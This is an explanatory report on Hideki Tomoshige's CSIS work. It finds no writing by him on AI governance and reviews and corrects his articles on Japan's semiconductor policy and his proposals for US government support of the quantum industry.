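# Hideki Tomoshige's Work on Technology Policy and the CSIS Writing on Japan's AI Governance

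## Who is Hideki Tomoshige, and has Tomoshige written about AI governance?

Hideki Tomoshige is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington. Tomoshige's known work covers semiconductors, quantum technology, regional centres of innovation and the screening of foreign investment in the United States. English-language searches found no publication by Tomoshige on AI governance, including AI regulation, Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act, Japan's AI Safety Institute, or the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI that began in 2023. CSIS has published reports on Japan's AI policy, but other people wrote them, chiefly Hiroki Habuka, a law professor and former official at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

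*Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*, one of two articles on Japanese chips that Tomoshige wrote in 2022, carries a notice stating that CSIS takes no policy positions and that the views are the author's alone. A CSIS report on Japan's AI law is therefore evidence of its author's views, but not of the views of a colleague in another program, even one from the same country.

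### Career

Tomoshige holds a bachelor's degree in law from Keio University in Japan and a master's degree in American foreign policy and international economics from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. According to CSIS's profile, Tomoshige researched cybersecurity and economic security for a member of the Diet, Japan's parliament, before joining the program at CSIS. Economic security roughly means protecting a country's supply chains and key technologies from foreign pressure, and much of Tomoshige's later writing on chips is also about this problem.

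Tomoshige signed both 2022 articles as a CSIS intern (the second is CSIS's *Japanese Semiconductor Industrial Policymaking in the Twenty-First Century*) and a July 2025 commentary, CSIS's *Progress Toward Practical Areas of Quantum Technology*, as an associate fellow. The profile now lists Tomoshige as a fellow. The Org, an online directory of organisations and their staff, adds posts as a research associate at CSIS and a visiting researcher at the Center for Rule-making Strategies, and membership of the Young Leaders program at the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu. These details call for some caution, because the entry has no date and describes Tomoshige as still studying for the master's degree that CSIS lists as finished.

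Tomoshige's program at CSIS, Renewing American Innovation, deals with innovation and industrial policy. Its page, CSIS's *Renewing American Innovation*, lists semiconductors, quantum technology, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology as examples of the technologies it covers. The program's aims include bringing inventions to market and helping governments run industrial strategies. This work concerns how a country develops an industry, including questions such as who pays for the first factory or who buys a product that is still expensive and unreliable. AI governance concerns what the developers and users of AI systems owe to other people and how they can be held to it. The two fields overlap, for instance where a government restricts the export of chips for training AI, but an author's views on one are of little help in guessing their views on the other.

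### Publications

CSIS's profile of Tomoshige shows only the ten latest items, from March to October 2026. Earlier pieces appear on CSIS's *Quantum* page and in a March 2026 listing from CSIS's *Renewing American Innovation*. That listing also includes *Pioneering Quantum-Supercomputing Integration*, a commentary on joining quantum computers to conventional supercomputers. The written pieces total fourteen, including the two articles from 2022.

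| Date | Work | Written with | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* (blog article) | None | Chips, Japan |
| 2022 | *Japanese Semiconductor Industrial Policymaking in the Twenty-First Century* (blog article) | None | Chips, Japan |
| 15 July 2025 | *Progress Toward Practical Areas of Quantum Technology* (commentary and podcast) | Phillip Singerman | State of quantum technology |
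| 29 January 2026 | *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* (report) | Phillip Singerman | Quantum, China |
| 20 February 2026 | *A National Asset* (report) | Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner, Thomas Howell, Phillip Singerman, Giulio Busulini | Quantum, Colorado |
| 9 March 2026 | *Pioneering Quantum-Supercomputing Integration* (commentary) | Shruti Sharma | Quantum computers and supercomputers |
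| 16 March 2026 | *Government as a Demand Creator for the Quantum Industry* (commentary and podcast) | Phillip Singerman | Government as a buyer of quantum technology |
| 16 March 2026 | *Investing in National Assets for Quantum Commercialization* (commentary and podcast) | Phillip Singerman | Public investment in quantum technology |
| 16 March 2026 | *Chicago's Emerging Quantum Innovation Cluster* (report) | Collective byline, "CSIS Scholars" | Quantum, Chicago |
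| 30 March 2026 | *Leveraging SBIR for Quantum Commercialization and Supply Chain Growth* (report) | Phillip Singerman | Federal research funding for small firms |
| 15 April 2026 | *Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem* (report) | Sujai Shivakumar, Jeffrey D. Bean | Chips, India |
| 27 April 2026 | *NSF's Key Role in Economic and National Security* (newsletter) | None | US National Science Foundation |
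| 10 September 2026 | *Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure* (commentary) | None | Physical needs of quantum computing |
| 7 October 2026 | *Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level* (report) | Bailey Crane | Chips, Texas |

Nine of the fourteen pieces are about quantum technology and four are about chips. Phillip Singerman, a non-resident senior adviser to the program, co-wrote six of them, so readers often can't separate Tomoshige's own contribution from a co-author's. Only the two articles from 2022 are mainly about Japan. Since then Tomoshige has written mostly about what the United States should do, with one report each on China and India.

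According to CSIS's profile, Tomoshige has written extensively on the legislation to reform the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. None of that writing turned up under Tomoshige's name, so it is missing from the table.

### Where AI comes into the work

Tomoshige comes closest to writing about AI in a short part of the July 2025 commentary with Singerman. The commentary covers five areas of quantum technology, the last of which is "quantum AI and quantum data centers". Much of that part concerns quantum machine learning, the attempt to use quantum computers to make machine learning faster, more efficient or more accurate. As of mid-2025, Tomoshige and Singerman saw no commercial applications for it because quantum computers were not ready.

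They put more weight on a hybrid method, in which a quantum computer carries out a calculation and a conventional computer then uses machine learning to adjust the calculation's parameters. AI could also help quantum research by improving hardware design, finding better algorithms for controlling the devices, correcting their errors and analysing their output. The section ends with the idea of housing quantum machines in ordinary data centres, and quotes Patrick Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, who expects the data centre of 2030 to have a quantum corner next to its AI corner.

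All of this treats AI as a tool and as a source of demand for computing power. The commentary closes by advising the United States to monitor quantum technology closely as it develops, so that its quantum policy is effective. It does not discuss how AI systems should be tested, what their makers should disclose or who should be held responsible for harm. Elsewhere, the two authors suggest that quantum technology may turn out to be as transformative as AI. The 2022 chip articles do not mention AI, and the second attributes the rising demand for power semiconductors to electric vehicles and smartphones.

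Tomoshige's colleagues in the program have written more directly about AI than Tomoshige has. CSIS's *American Innovation* page includes a November 2025 report on American leadership in AI by Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma, and an October 2025 post by Sujai Shivakumar and Thomas Howell opposing the GAIN AI Act, a US bill on sales of AI chips. The program's recent posts also include Sharma's May 2026 newsletter on the AI workforce. Shivakumar, but not Tomoshige, was among the twelve CSIS authors who responded jointly to the Trump administration's AI plan in July 2025. These pieces still tend to focus on competitiveness, funding and skills, as one would expect from the program.

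### How far the search reaches

The English-language searches paired Tomoshige's name with AI governance, the Hiroshima AI Process, CFIUS, the Pacific Forum and CSIS's newsletters, and separate ones covered posts from 2023 and 2024. They found no piece on AI governance, and nothing on any subject under Tomoshige's byline from either year.

Tomoshige may have written about AI even though the searches found no such article. They also missed the CFIUS writing, which CSIS describes as extensive, so they could have missed an article on AI too. The two years for which they found nothing are when the G7 negotiated the Hiroshima AI Process and Japan began to consider an AI law, so an article on either would most likely date from then. Searches in English are also a poor way to find articles in Japanese, which an author with a background in Japanese politics might well have written.

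CSIS's profile of Tomoshige is probably the better evidence. It lists quantum technology, semiconductors and regional innovation hubs, and even mentions CFIUS. It doesn't mention AI. The phrase "other science and technology policies" could include AI, but in late 2026 a think tank would be unlikely to leave a substantial body of work on AI governance out of the named topics. An isolated article or talk is still quite possible.

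### A possible confusion with Hiroki Habuka

The expectation that Tomoshige has written on AI governance might come from confusion with Habuka, though this is only a possibility. Both are Japanese authors who write on technology policy for CSIS, studied law in Japan, and have worked close to Japanese policymaking. Their subjects also involve the same ministry, METI, which drew up the chip strategy that Tomoshige described in 2022 and employed Habuka as deputy director for global digital governance.

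Their careers are otherwise quite separate. Habuka is a non-resident fellow with CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center, a different program from Tomoshige's. CSIS's profile also lists Habuka as a research professor at Kyoto University's law school and chief executive of Smart Governance. Habuka is representative director of the AI Governance Association, the largest body of its kind in Japan. The profile lists five publications by Habuka between February 2023 and October 2025, all on AI governance, one of them written with David U. Socol de la Osa. The first came out only months after Tomoshige's chip articles.

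A third Japanese author, Tagui Ichikawa, could also be confused with the other two. Ichikawa wrote a June 2025 report on Japan's AI governance strategy for a different part of CSIS, the Japan Chair. The quickest way to tell the three apart is to check the program listed beside the author's name. Work from Renewing American Innovation may be Tomoshige's, while Habuka is affiliated with the Wadhwani AI Center.

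### Some terms

Writers on Japan's AI policy use *soft law* to mean guidelines and codes without legal force, which governments use in place of statutes or alongside them. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, Ichikawa (2025) describes Japan's approach as soft law and connects it with the country's culture and its wish to promote innovation. The approach relies on voluntary efforts by businesses. The main example is the "AI Guidelines for Business" of April 2024. Ichikawa says METI and the communications ministry produced them by merging several older sets of guidelines and updating them for generative AI. The government revised the merged guidelines in March 2025.

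The Hiroshima AI Process is soft law between countries. The G7 launched it in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to promote what the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) calls "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". By the end of October 2023 it had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Each has eleven points and is voluntary, according to the official texts collected in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Under the code, developers should, among other things, identify risks, watch for weaknesses after release and report publicly on their systems. In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, announced a wider Friends Group supported by 49 countries and regions, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's CSIS report, *Shaping Global AI Governance*.

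In Tomoshige's articles on chips, a *foundry* is a company or plant that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, so those firms can concentrate on design without owning a factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC, founded in 1987, was the first to make this its whole business. A *process node* is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a more advanced generation, with finer circuits that run faster and use less power. Tomoshige's second article treats 20 to 40 nm as mid-range and 5 to 16 nm as higher-end. At the time, Japan's factories could make logic chips, the kind that process data, only at 40 nm or larger.

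## What does Tomoshige say about Japan's semiconductor policy?

Tomoshige argues that public money and cooperation between rival firms helped Japan lead the world in chips in the 1980s. In Tomoshige's account, Japan then lost that lead because of a trade agreement with the United States and because its own companies were slow to specialise. Tomoshige mostly describes the government's plans for the revival that began in 2021, and recommends that Americans study them so that the two countries can work together.

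Later research supports the broad account of the decline, but several details are wrong, including two claims about research in the 1970s and the dollar value of the largest subsidies.

### Rise and decline

In the CSIS article on the industry's history, Tomoshige starts with the boom in Japanese consumer electronics, which created a large domestic market for chips. In 1976 the government and the main computer companies set up the Super LSI Technology Research Association to do joint research. (LSI stands for large-scale integration, or putting very many components on one chip.) Because the members were competitors, their joint laboratory worked only on fundamental technology, which limited how much they could learn of each other's secrets. Smaller groups did applied research on design and devices in two other laboratories. Makers of equipment and raw materials also took part. Tomoshige credits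 the project with giving the companies a common technical base, and notes that Japanese firms had 51 percent of world chip sales by 1988.

By then the United States was accusing Japanese firms of dumping, or selling chips at unfairly low prices, while Japan kept foreign chips out of its market. Japan feared losing access to American customers and made concessions in the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986. The US government gained the power to set minimum prices for chips in the United States, and the foreign share of Japan's market was to rise from 10 to 20 percent. Tomoshige argues that these terms weakened Japanese firms abroad and at home, and let American and South Korean companies take their place.

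Tomoshige also blames the companies. From the late 1990s the industry was dividing into firms that designed chips and foundries that made them, but most Japanese firms went on doing both. The government tried to change this. In 2001 it put more than $300 million into the "Hinomaru Foundry", a shared factory for 11 companies. In 2005 it asked Hitachi, Toshiba and Renesas to build a joint plant for 65 nm chips. The three companies abandoned the project the next year because they saw no commercial future for it.

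Tomoshige gives two reasons why the companies did not adapt. The first is that sales of digital products in Japan were flat, so firms had little to invest and would not give up any division that still earned revenue. The second is that joint research had gradually made their technology too similar, which left the industry less able to respond when the market changed. Tomoshige does not draw this conclusion, but if the second reason is right, the government was trying to solve the problem with more of what had helped cause it, since the Hinomaru Foundry and the 2005 plant were also joint projects.

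### Errors in the account of the 1970s

Tomoshige writes that research and development (R&D) on chip-making equipment grew from 2 percent of Japan's total R&D spending at the start of the 1970s to 26 percent in 1977. This can hardly be right, because it would mean that a quarter of the country's research spending went into machines for a single industry. Tomoshige cites a report from Ritsumeikan Business School. The original is probably Koezuka's (肥塚) 1992 article in Ritsumeikan University's economics journal, *日本半導体製造装置産業の分析* ("An analysis of Japan's semiconductor equipment industry"). In a passage on government help for the chip industry, Koezuka uses the same figures for the share of R&D spending covered by subsidies, which was 2 percent or less before the 1970s and 26 percent in 1977. By 1980, after the association's work had ended, it was below 2 percent again.

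The corrected figure fits Tomoshige's argument quite well, since it shows that the state paid for a substantial part of the industry's research. The state did so for only a few years, though.

Tomoshige's figure of $300 million for government spending on the association also seems too high. Koezuka puts the whole budget at 70 billion yen, of which 29 billion came from the government. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025), a study of the industry's decline and revival, reports that estimates of the subsidy are typically about $150 million. Tomoshige's figure is closer to the cost of the entire project, more than half of which the companies paid.

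Tomoshige's other doubtful claim is that the association's great achievement was electron beam lithography, a way of drawing circuit patterns with a beam of electrons, which he says ASML, Nikon and Canon eventually commercialised. The association did develop such machines. But the beam draws shapes one at a time, as the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Electron Beam Lithography System* explains, and this is far too slow for mass production. Its main use was in making masks, the master patterns from which factories print chips. Mask-making by the older method had come to take more than 100 hours, so the new machines indirectly helped firms produce more complex chips.

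Nikon and Canon sold chip factories steppers, which project light through a mask and repeat the pattern across a silicon wafer. Nikon launched its first commercial model in 1980 and Canon followed in 1984, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography*. The association had also commissioned a prototype stepper. Shoichiro Yoshida, who was in charge of building it and later became Nikon's president, called the company's success "a gift from this" in the museum's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*. So Tomoshige is right that the project helped Nikon, but names the wrong machine.

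ASML doesn't belong in the story. The company's historian, van Duijn (2024), recounts in *ASML's founding story* that Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984 to sell a stepper from Philips's laboratories. Philips researchers already had a prototype in 1974, two years before the Japanese association existed.

### Later explanations of the decline

Negrine and colleagues give much the same two causes as Tomoshige, as does Akabane (2026) in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*. Both works cite Tomoshige on these points, so they are not independent confirmation. They add most by drawing on a good deal of other research.

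Negrine and colleagues explain more precisely how the trade agreement hurt Japanese firms. Those firms had to respect minimum prices in other countries as well as in the United States, while South Korean firms did not and could undercut them in memory chips. The yen had also risen sharply after the Plaza Accord, a 1985 agreement on exchange rates, which made all Japanese exports more expensive. Tomoshige's history article leaves out the yen's rise, so it probably attributes too much of the harm to the trade agreement. Akabane adds that the explicit target of 20 percent for foreign chips dates from the revised agreement of 1991.

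The later authors find more reasons for the companies' failure to adapt. Japanese firms made very reliable memory chips for mainframe computers, but the growth of the 1990s was in personal computers, whose makers wanted cheap chips and replaced their models quickly. Some Japanese companies offered to manufacture for outside designers but, according to Negrine and colleagues, asked for so much detail about the products that customers feared for their designs. TSMC, by contrast, could promise never to compete with a client because its charter barred it from selling chips of its own. Japan also produced few new firms. In 2004 it had more than 50 electronics companies with revenues above $1 billion, all founded before 1968.

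The weakest part of Tomoshige's explanation is the claim, made without an example, that joint research made the firms too alike. Koezuka records that the association's members kept chip design out of the programme and did that work separately. According to a Japanese-language history from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, staff at first did not want to share their know-how with rivals, and the laboratory's head won them over by limiting the work to "basic and common" technology. The firms may have been alike because they were all large electronics groups that made many kinds of products. Negrine and colleagues repeat the claim about standardisation, partly on Tomoshige's authority. They also cite Tomoshige for the point that companies held back their best people from joint projects, but that point is in neither of the 2022 articles.

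Koezuka, writing thirty years before Tomoshige, estimates the association's achievements more carefully. In Koezuka's view, Japan's equipment makers would have become more competitive in the 1980s without it, but it may have triggered their rapid move into world markets.

### Autonomy and indispensability

The CSIS article on current policy begins with the politicians behind the revival, more than 100 members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) who formed a parliamentary group on chips in May 2021. The group's chairman, Amari Akira, called for over $100 billion of public and private investment in ten years. Tomoshige sorts the government's measures under two aims from an LDP paper. Strategic autonomy means meeting Japan's security needs without depending too much on other countries. Strategic indispensability means building up the parts of the supply chain in which Japan is strong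 or could be. Akabane calls the first defensive and the second offensive.

Most of the money for autonomy went into factories. The government offered up to $4.76 billion for a plant that TSMC was building in Kumamoto prefecture with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso, and up to $929 million for a plant of the memory-chip maker Kioxia. Tomoshige also includes raw materials under autonomy. Japan got 60 percent of its rare earth imports from China, and a change to its mining law made it possible to survey and develop seabed deposits near Minamitori Island.

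Tomoshige lists, under indispensability, about $420 million for research on advanced manufacturing between 2021 and 2025. Part of it paid for a pilot line for 2 nm chips at a national research institute, with equipment from Tokyo Electron, Screen and Canon. Another part paid for work with TSMC on stacking and packaging chips. About $500 million more went to power semiconductors, which handle high voltages and large currents. The government also subsidised 134 companies to expand production in Japan, so that the rest of the world would keep needing Japanese materials and equipment.

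Tomoshige's two largest dollar figures are too high. *Japan Seeks to Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry*, a 2023 CSIS report by three of Tomoshige's colleagues, puts the Kumamoto subsidy at 476 billion yen ($3.5 billion) and Kioxia's at 92.9 billion yen ($680 million). Tomoshige's figures match a conversion at 100 yen to the dollar, but the yen was worth considerably less at the time. The smaller dollar figures may also be too high.

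Tomoshige's case for working with the United States is brief. In May 2022, the two countries' leaders called for a joint task force on next-generation semiconductors, and in July the US government promised to cooperate closely with Japan on chip supply. Tomoshige argues that for this to succeed, each side needs to understand the other's institutions and policies. That is a sensible reason to study Japan's policy, but it doesn't support any particular joint project. Tomoshige doesn't discuss who would pay or who would own the results. Tomoshige also doesn't ask whether the dispute of the 1980s might make Japanese companies wary, although the history article would have been a good basis for doing so.

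### Kumamoto and Rapidus since 2022

The Kumamoto plant has largely met the government's goals. Construction began in April 2022, and since late 2024 the plant has produced chips at 12 to 28 nm for cars, industrial machines and consumer electronics. Japan now has some of the mid-range and higher-end production that Tomoshige described as missing. The government has promised another 732 billion yen for a second plant. Negrine and colleagues expected this plant to make chips down to 6 nm by the end of 2027, while Akabane, writing in April 2026, gives 3 to 4 nm.

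It is debatable whether a foreign-controlled plant makes Japan more autonomous. TSMC holds over 80 percent of the operating company, and Akabane cites critics who object that mask design and the final stages of production remain in Taiwan. Akabane still judges the project a success by the LDP's own standards, because Japanese suppliers gain a customer and Japanese carmakers gain a nearby source of chips. According to CSIS's 2023 report, the government's chip subsidies also require at least ten years of production in Japan and priority for domestic buyers during shortages. The economic benefits are harder to establish. A regional financial group forecast a gain of $51 billion over ten years, but Negrine and colleagues point out that such estimates come from, or rely on data from, parties with a stake in the project. They also report that weak demand and competition in older types of chip have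 slowed the expansion.

Rapidus is a much bigger gamble. Eight large Japanese companies back this new foundry in Hokkaido, which plans to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027 with technology from IBM. Japan's most advanced logic-chip factories were still working at 40 nm when Rapidus started, and no company has made such a jump before. By 2025 the government had approved 1.72 trillion yen in subsidies, according to Akabane. Mass production will need about 5 trillion yen in all, and private investors had contributed little by mid-2025. The electronics industry association JEITA reported in May 2026 that Rapidus had made 2 nm test chips (*国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版*, "Semiconductor strategy for strengthening international competitiveness"). Rapidus is still a long way from producing millions of good chips at a price customers will pay.

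It is also unclear who those customers will be. Tomoshige's colleagues expected the companies behind Rapidus to buy many of its chips. Akabane thinks most buyers will be American, because Japan has almost no industry that uses 2 nm chips, and concludes that Rapidus does little to secure Japan's own supply. Rapidus would also depend on ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines it needs.

Akabane judges Rapidus as a project for autonomy. Tomoshige classed 2 nm research under indispensability, and hoped it would make Japan an integral part of the global supply chain. By that standard, selling to Americans would be a good result. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel already have the technology for chips this advanced, so customers could do without Rapidus unless it offers something different. Rapidus plans to make small batches of specialised chips very quickly, but it has not yet shown that enough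 customers want this.

### AI chips and cooperation with the United States

Neither of the 2022 articles discusses AI, so what follows is later context, not Tomoshige's view. Negrine and colleagues now call AI the dominant force in chip development, because training large models takes enormous computing power and the most advanced processors. JEITA reports that the world chip market will probably reach $1 trillion in 2026, four years earlier than forecast. The Japanese government had aimed to triple domestic chip sales to 15 trillion yen by 2030, and now appears to be adding a target of 40 trillion yen for 2040.

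So far, little of the AI boom has reached Kumamoto, whose first plant makes older types of chips. TSMC's plant in Arizona makes chips at 3 to 5 nm for customers such as Nvidia and became profitable quickly, according to Negrine and colleagues. This strengthens the commercial case for Rapidus, which is aiming at AI and data centres, but it doesn't remove the technical risk.

Cooperation with the United States has gone beyond the task force Tomoshige mentioned. Rapidus has sent more than 100 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, and Japan has subsidised the American firm Micron to make memory chips in Hiroshima. But old resentments remain. According to CSIS's 2023 report, a senior Rapidus executive, Orii Yasumitsu, called American export controls on chips "too aggressive" in March 2023 and recalled that US regulation had weakened Japan's industry before.

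In October 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum technology, nuclear fusion and other fields. On AI, they said they intended to pursue policies that favour innovation and to promote exports of AI technology, including hardware. The 2022 agreements Tomoshige discussed were about securing the supply of chips, whereas this one also covers the AI systems that run on them.

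## What does Tomoshige argue about quantum technology and government support for industry?

In a series of works from 2026, Tomoshige and several co-authors argue that the US government should not only fund quantum research but also buy early products, maintain test facilities that companies can share, and give quantum suppliers more of its grants for small firms. They explain well why private investors hold back, but say little about what these measures should cost.

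Quantum technology uses the behaviour of matter and light at very small scales. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and a large and reliable one could solve some problems far faster than any conventional computer. Quantum sensors measure things such as time, motion and magnetic fields very precisely. Quantum networks can carry encryption keys in a way that reveals eavesdropping.

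### China's quantum programme

In *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*, Tomoshige and Singerman (2026) trace two decades of Chinese policy and then review the country's progress in computing, communication, sensing, materials and quantum AI. They make few direct comparisons with the United States. They mainly argue that long-term public funding has given China practical know-how as well as good research.

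The city of Hefei is their best example. In 2001 a national research programme funded a quantum laboratory there, when some Chinese critics were calling the field "pseudoscience". Scientists from the local university later founded two of the country's main quantum companies, QuantumCTek in 2009 and Origin Quantum in 2017. The province launched a $1.4 billion quantum fund in 2017, and two of Hefei's investment funds have "risk tolerance levels" of 40 and 50 percent, which presumably means they accept losses on about that share of their investments. A new national venture fund will approach 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) and put at least 70 percent into young companies, but quantum technology is only one of its fields.

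China's record is strongest in quantum communication. It launched the first quantum satellite in 2016 and now has a fibre network of more than 12,000 kilometres. In computing, one series of machines grew from 62 qubits in 2021 to 107 in 2025, and a separate machine has 504. China is also replacing foreign suppliers. Origin Quantum's co-founder says that Chinese firms developed 80 percent of the hardware and software in its Wukong computer. Tomoshige and Singerman found little public evidence that China is working on connecting quantum computers to supercomputers.

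The January report is good evidence that China is a serious rival to the United States, but not that it is ahead. Much of the report's evidence comes from people with an interest in the result. The figure of 5.5 million users for China's quantum encryption service, for example, comes from the chairman of the company that sells it. It is also hard to tell from a computer's number of qubits how often it makes mistakes. Two of the Chinese machines reportedly rival those of IBM and Google, but Tomoshige and Singerman acknowledge that no third party has verified this. In CSIS's *Unleashing Quantum's Potential*, experts judge that the United States still leads China overall, though its lead is at risk.

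It ends with a single, very general recommendation that the United States carry out a quantum strategy of its own. Tomoshige and Singerman gave the details in three pieces published in March.

### The government as an early customer

The first proposal addresses a shortage of buyers. In *Government as a Demand Creator for the Quantum Industry*, Tomoshige and Singerman (2026) argue that private investors avoid quantum technology because it takes years to develop, it may fail and nobody knows who will buy it. A company also can't easily keep all the profit from the knowledge it pays to acquire. The lack of investment then slows development and raises costs, which puts off more investors. If the government promised to buy quantum products, companies could show investors a future customer.

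Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The government agreed to buy 455 million doses at a set price before clinical trials had finished. Manufacturers could build factories and arrange distribution during the trials because they knew they had a buyer.

The comparison with vaccines is weak because everyone knew what a successful vaccine would do and that millions of people would need it at once. The government would first have to find out which quantum computers are worth buying. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) already has a programme for this, the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which tests whether any design can, by 2033, produce results worth more than they cost. A company can receive up to $1 million for a six-month concept study, up to $15 million for a year of planning and up to $300 million for up to three years of verification.

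Tomoshige and Singerman object that a company can do well in this programme and still have no customer. They propose that agencies give priority in later contracts to companies that meet the programme's standards. The contracts would also set a deadline for companies to move to the commercial market.

The proposal suits sensors better than computers. Some sensors are close to practical use, and the military needs navigation that works without GPS. Agencies could sign multiyear, fixed-price contracts with milestones for the prototype, the pilot and mass production. For computers, the authors suggest that the Department of Energy promise to buy computing time once a machine is finished, which would leave more of the risk of failure with the builder. They say Europe and Japan are ahead of the United States in connecting quantum machines to supercomputers, which is also the subject of Tomoshige's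 March commentary with Shruti Sharma.

### Shared national facilities

A guaranteed customer doesn't help a company much if it can't test its product. *Investing in National Assets for Quantum Commercialization* (Tomoshige and Singerman, 2026) argues that most quantum companies can't afford their own testbeds for trying out equipment or foundries for making specialised chips. Each company would need such a facility only some of the time, so sharing one makes sense, but no single company has much reason to build it for the others.

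They give the example of the very cold chambers in which some quantum devices work. Testing one can take six to twelve months, and engineers need to test it together with the wiring, control electronics and detectors, because a change to one part affects the rest. A small firm that makes only the detector could bring it to a shared testbed, try it in a complete system and return with a better version, instead of having to buy or borrow everything else.

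Tomoshige and Singerman warn against funding such facilities only once. Hardware at the National Science Foundation's supercomputer centres of the 1980s quickly became obsolete. Older federal laboratories have also deteriorated. Many buildings of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, date from the 1950s and 1960s, and a worn-out steam line exploded at its headquarters in 2020. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that bad facilities reduced NIST researchers' productivity by up to 40 percent.

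This argument is strong for repairs but less complete for new facilities, because the authors don't estimate the cost or say who should decide which designs the testbeds serve. They acknowledge that no public cost figure exists even for modernising the quantum facilities of NIST and the Defense Department. Congress has also been reluctant to fund programmes it has approved. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised a national programme to give researchers access to quantum computers, but as of March 2026 Congress had not funded it.

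### Grants for small suppliers

In *Leveraging SBIR for Quantum Commercialization and Supply Chain Growth*, Singerman and Tomoshige (2026) see grants from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) as a way to support the small firms that make cables, lasers and other parts for quantum machines. Larger quantum companies depend on these firms, which are often too young and risky for private investors. SBIR dates from 1982 and requires federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research to set aside 3.2 percent of that money for small companies. The grants cover a feasibility study and then a prototype, and the government takes no share in the company.

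Maybell Quantum, a company in Colorado, makes equipment for very cold quantum systems. It won one grant to develop a flexible ribbon cable and a second in 2023 to scale up production. In 2024 it raised more than $25 million from private investors, and it now sells several products.

Maybell's case illustrates how the programme should work, but does not show that the grants caused the company's success. Singerman and Tomoshige reviewed 18 quantum companies in Colorado, all of which had won grants, so they could not compare them with similar companies that had not. Colorado's major NIST laboratory, strong universities and state support may also have helped. Their better evidence for the programme is a series of reviews by the National Academies, which found SBIR as a whole "sound in concept and effective in practice".

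From 2015 to 2023, agencies awarded about $400 million in SBIR grants for quantum work. The field received 1.7 percent of the Defense Department's awards. The authors think this share is too low for such an important technology, but they offer no way to decide the right one. They recommend that agencies invite more quantum proposals, favour first-time applicants, provide faster follow-on funding and hold companies strictly to targets for bringing products to market.

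In arguing for more money, they write that China has invested an estimated $15.3 billion in quantum technology, compared with $3.8 billion in public money in the United States. This needs correction, because CSIS's *Quick Take* traces both figures to a McKinsey chart of investments that governments had announced by 2023. Governments don't always spend what they announce, so the real gap could be quite different.

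The January and March pieces are part of a CSIS review that NIST requested. The Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry group, is cooperating in the review. The pieces recommend better buildings for NIST and more federal money for the consortium. The review therefore has ties to both organizations that would benefit, though the recommendations may well be good.

### The risk of buying too early

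The most serious objection to these proposals is that the government could spend years supporting machines that nobody else wants. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that quantum computers were not yet "a better, faster, cheaper solution to any known problem". The witness still favoured buying them, provided governments understood they were paying for perhaps a decade of development.

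That testimony came before the March commentary, in which Tomoshige and Singerman say that quantum computing has begun to show commercial value in particular applications, though they don't name one. *The Quantum Opportunity*, their CSIS program's introduction to the subject, is more cautious and says that commercial quantum applications "may be decades away".

They reply that the government should support several designs at once, to avoid committing to the wrong one, and should buy from companies that have passed DARPA's tests. The deadline for reaching the commercial market would then limit how long the government pays.

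The deadline matters most, but the authors don't say what should happen to a company that misses it. If the government is the main customer, ending the contract could destroy a supplier it has spent years trying to build up, so officials will be tempted to extend the contract. The abandoned joint factory of 2005, which Tomoshige covers in his history of Japanese chips, is a relevant warning, but the March pieces don't discuss it.

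### Preparing for physical shortages

Tomoshige wrote the September commentary, *Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure* (2026), alone, so it is the clearest guide to Tomoshige's own thinking on quantum policy. It argues that shortages of materials and equipment could hold back quantum computing even if the science succeeds. The likely shortages depend on the type of machine. Superconducting computers need refrigerators that use helium-3, a rare form of helium, to reach 10 to 20 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Computers that use single atoms or ions generally don't need such refrigerators, but they need very stable lasers, precise optics and vacuum equipment.

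Tomoshige draws on an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated the needs of superconducting computers in six scenarios up to 2045. He takes its main lesson to be that cooling equipment and helium-3 may become scarce before electricity does. The laboratory warns more broadly, on its page about the research, that without careful planning quantum computing's resource problems could match or exceed those of today's data centres.

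In the commentary, Tomoshige recommends that federal agencies first work out what they would need in several possible futures, including one in which superconducting machines dominate and one in which many designs coexist. If they find a weak point, they should support new suppliers at home or in allied countries. Tomoshige also calls for easier permits, training for technicians, and pilot sites that record helium losses, repairs and delays.

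This plan is more cautious than the one for early purchases, since the government would spend little until it had found a likely shortage. But Tomoshige thinks that commercial use may accelerate in the early 2030s and that suppliers will need years to prepare, so agencies may have to choose what to support before they know which design will succeed.

### Chips in India and Texas, and foreign investment

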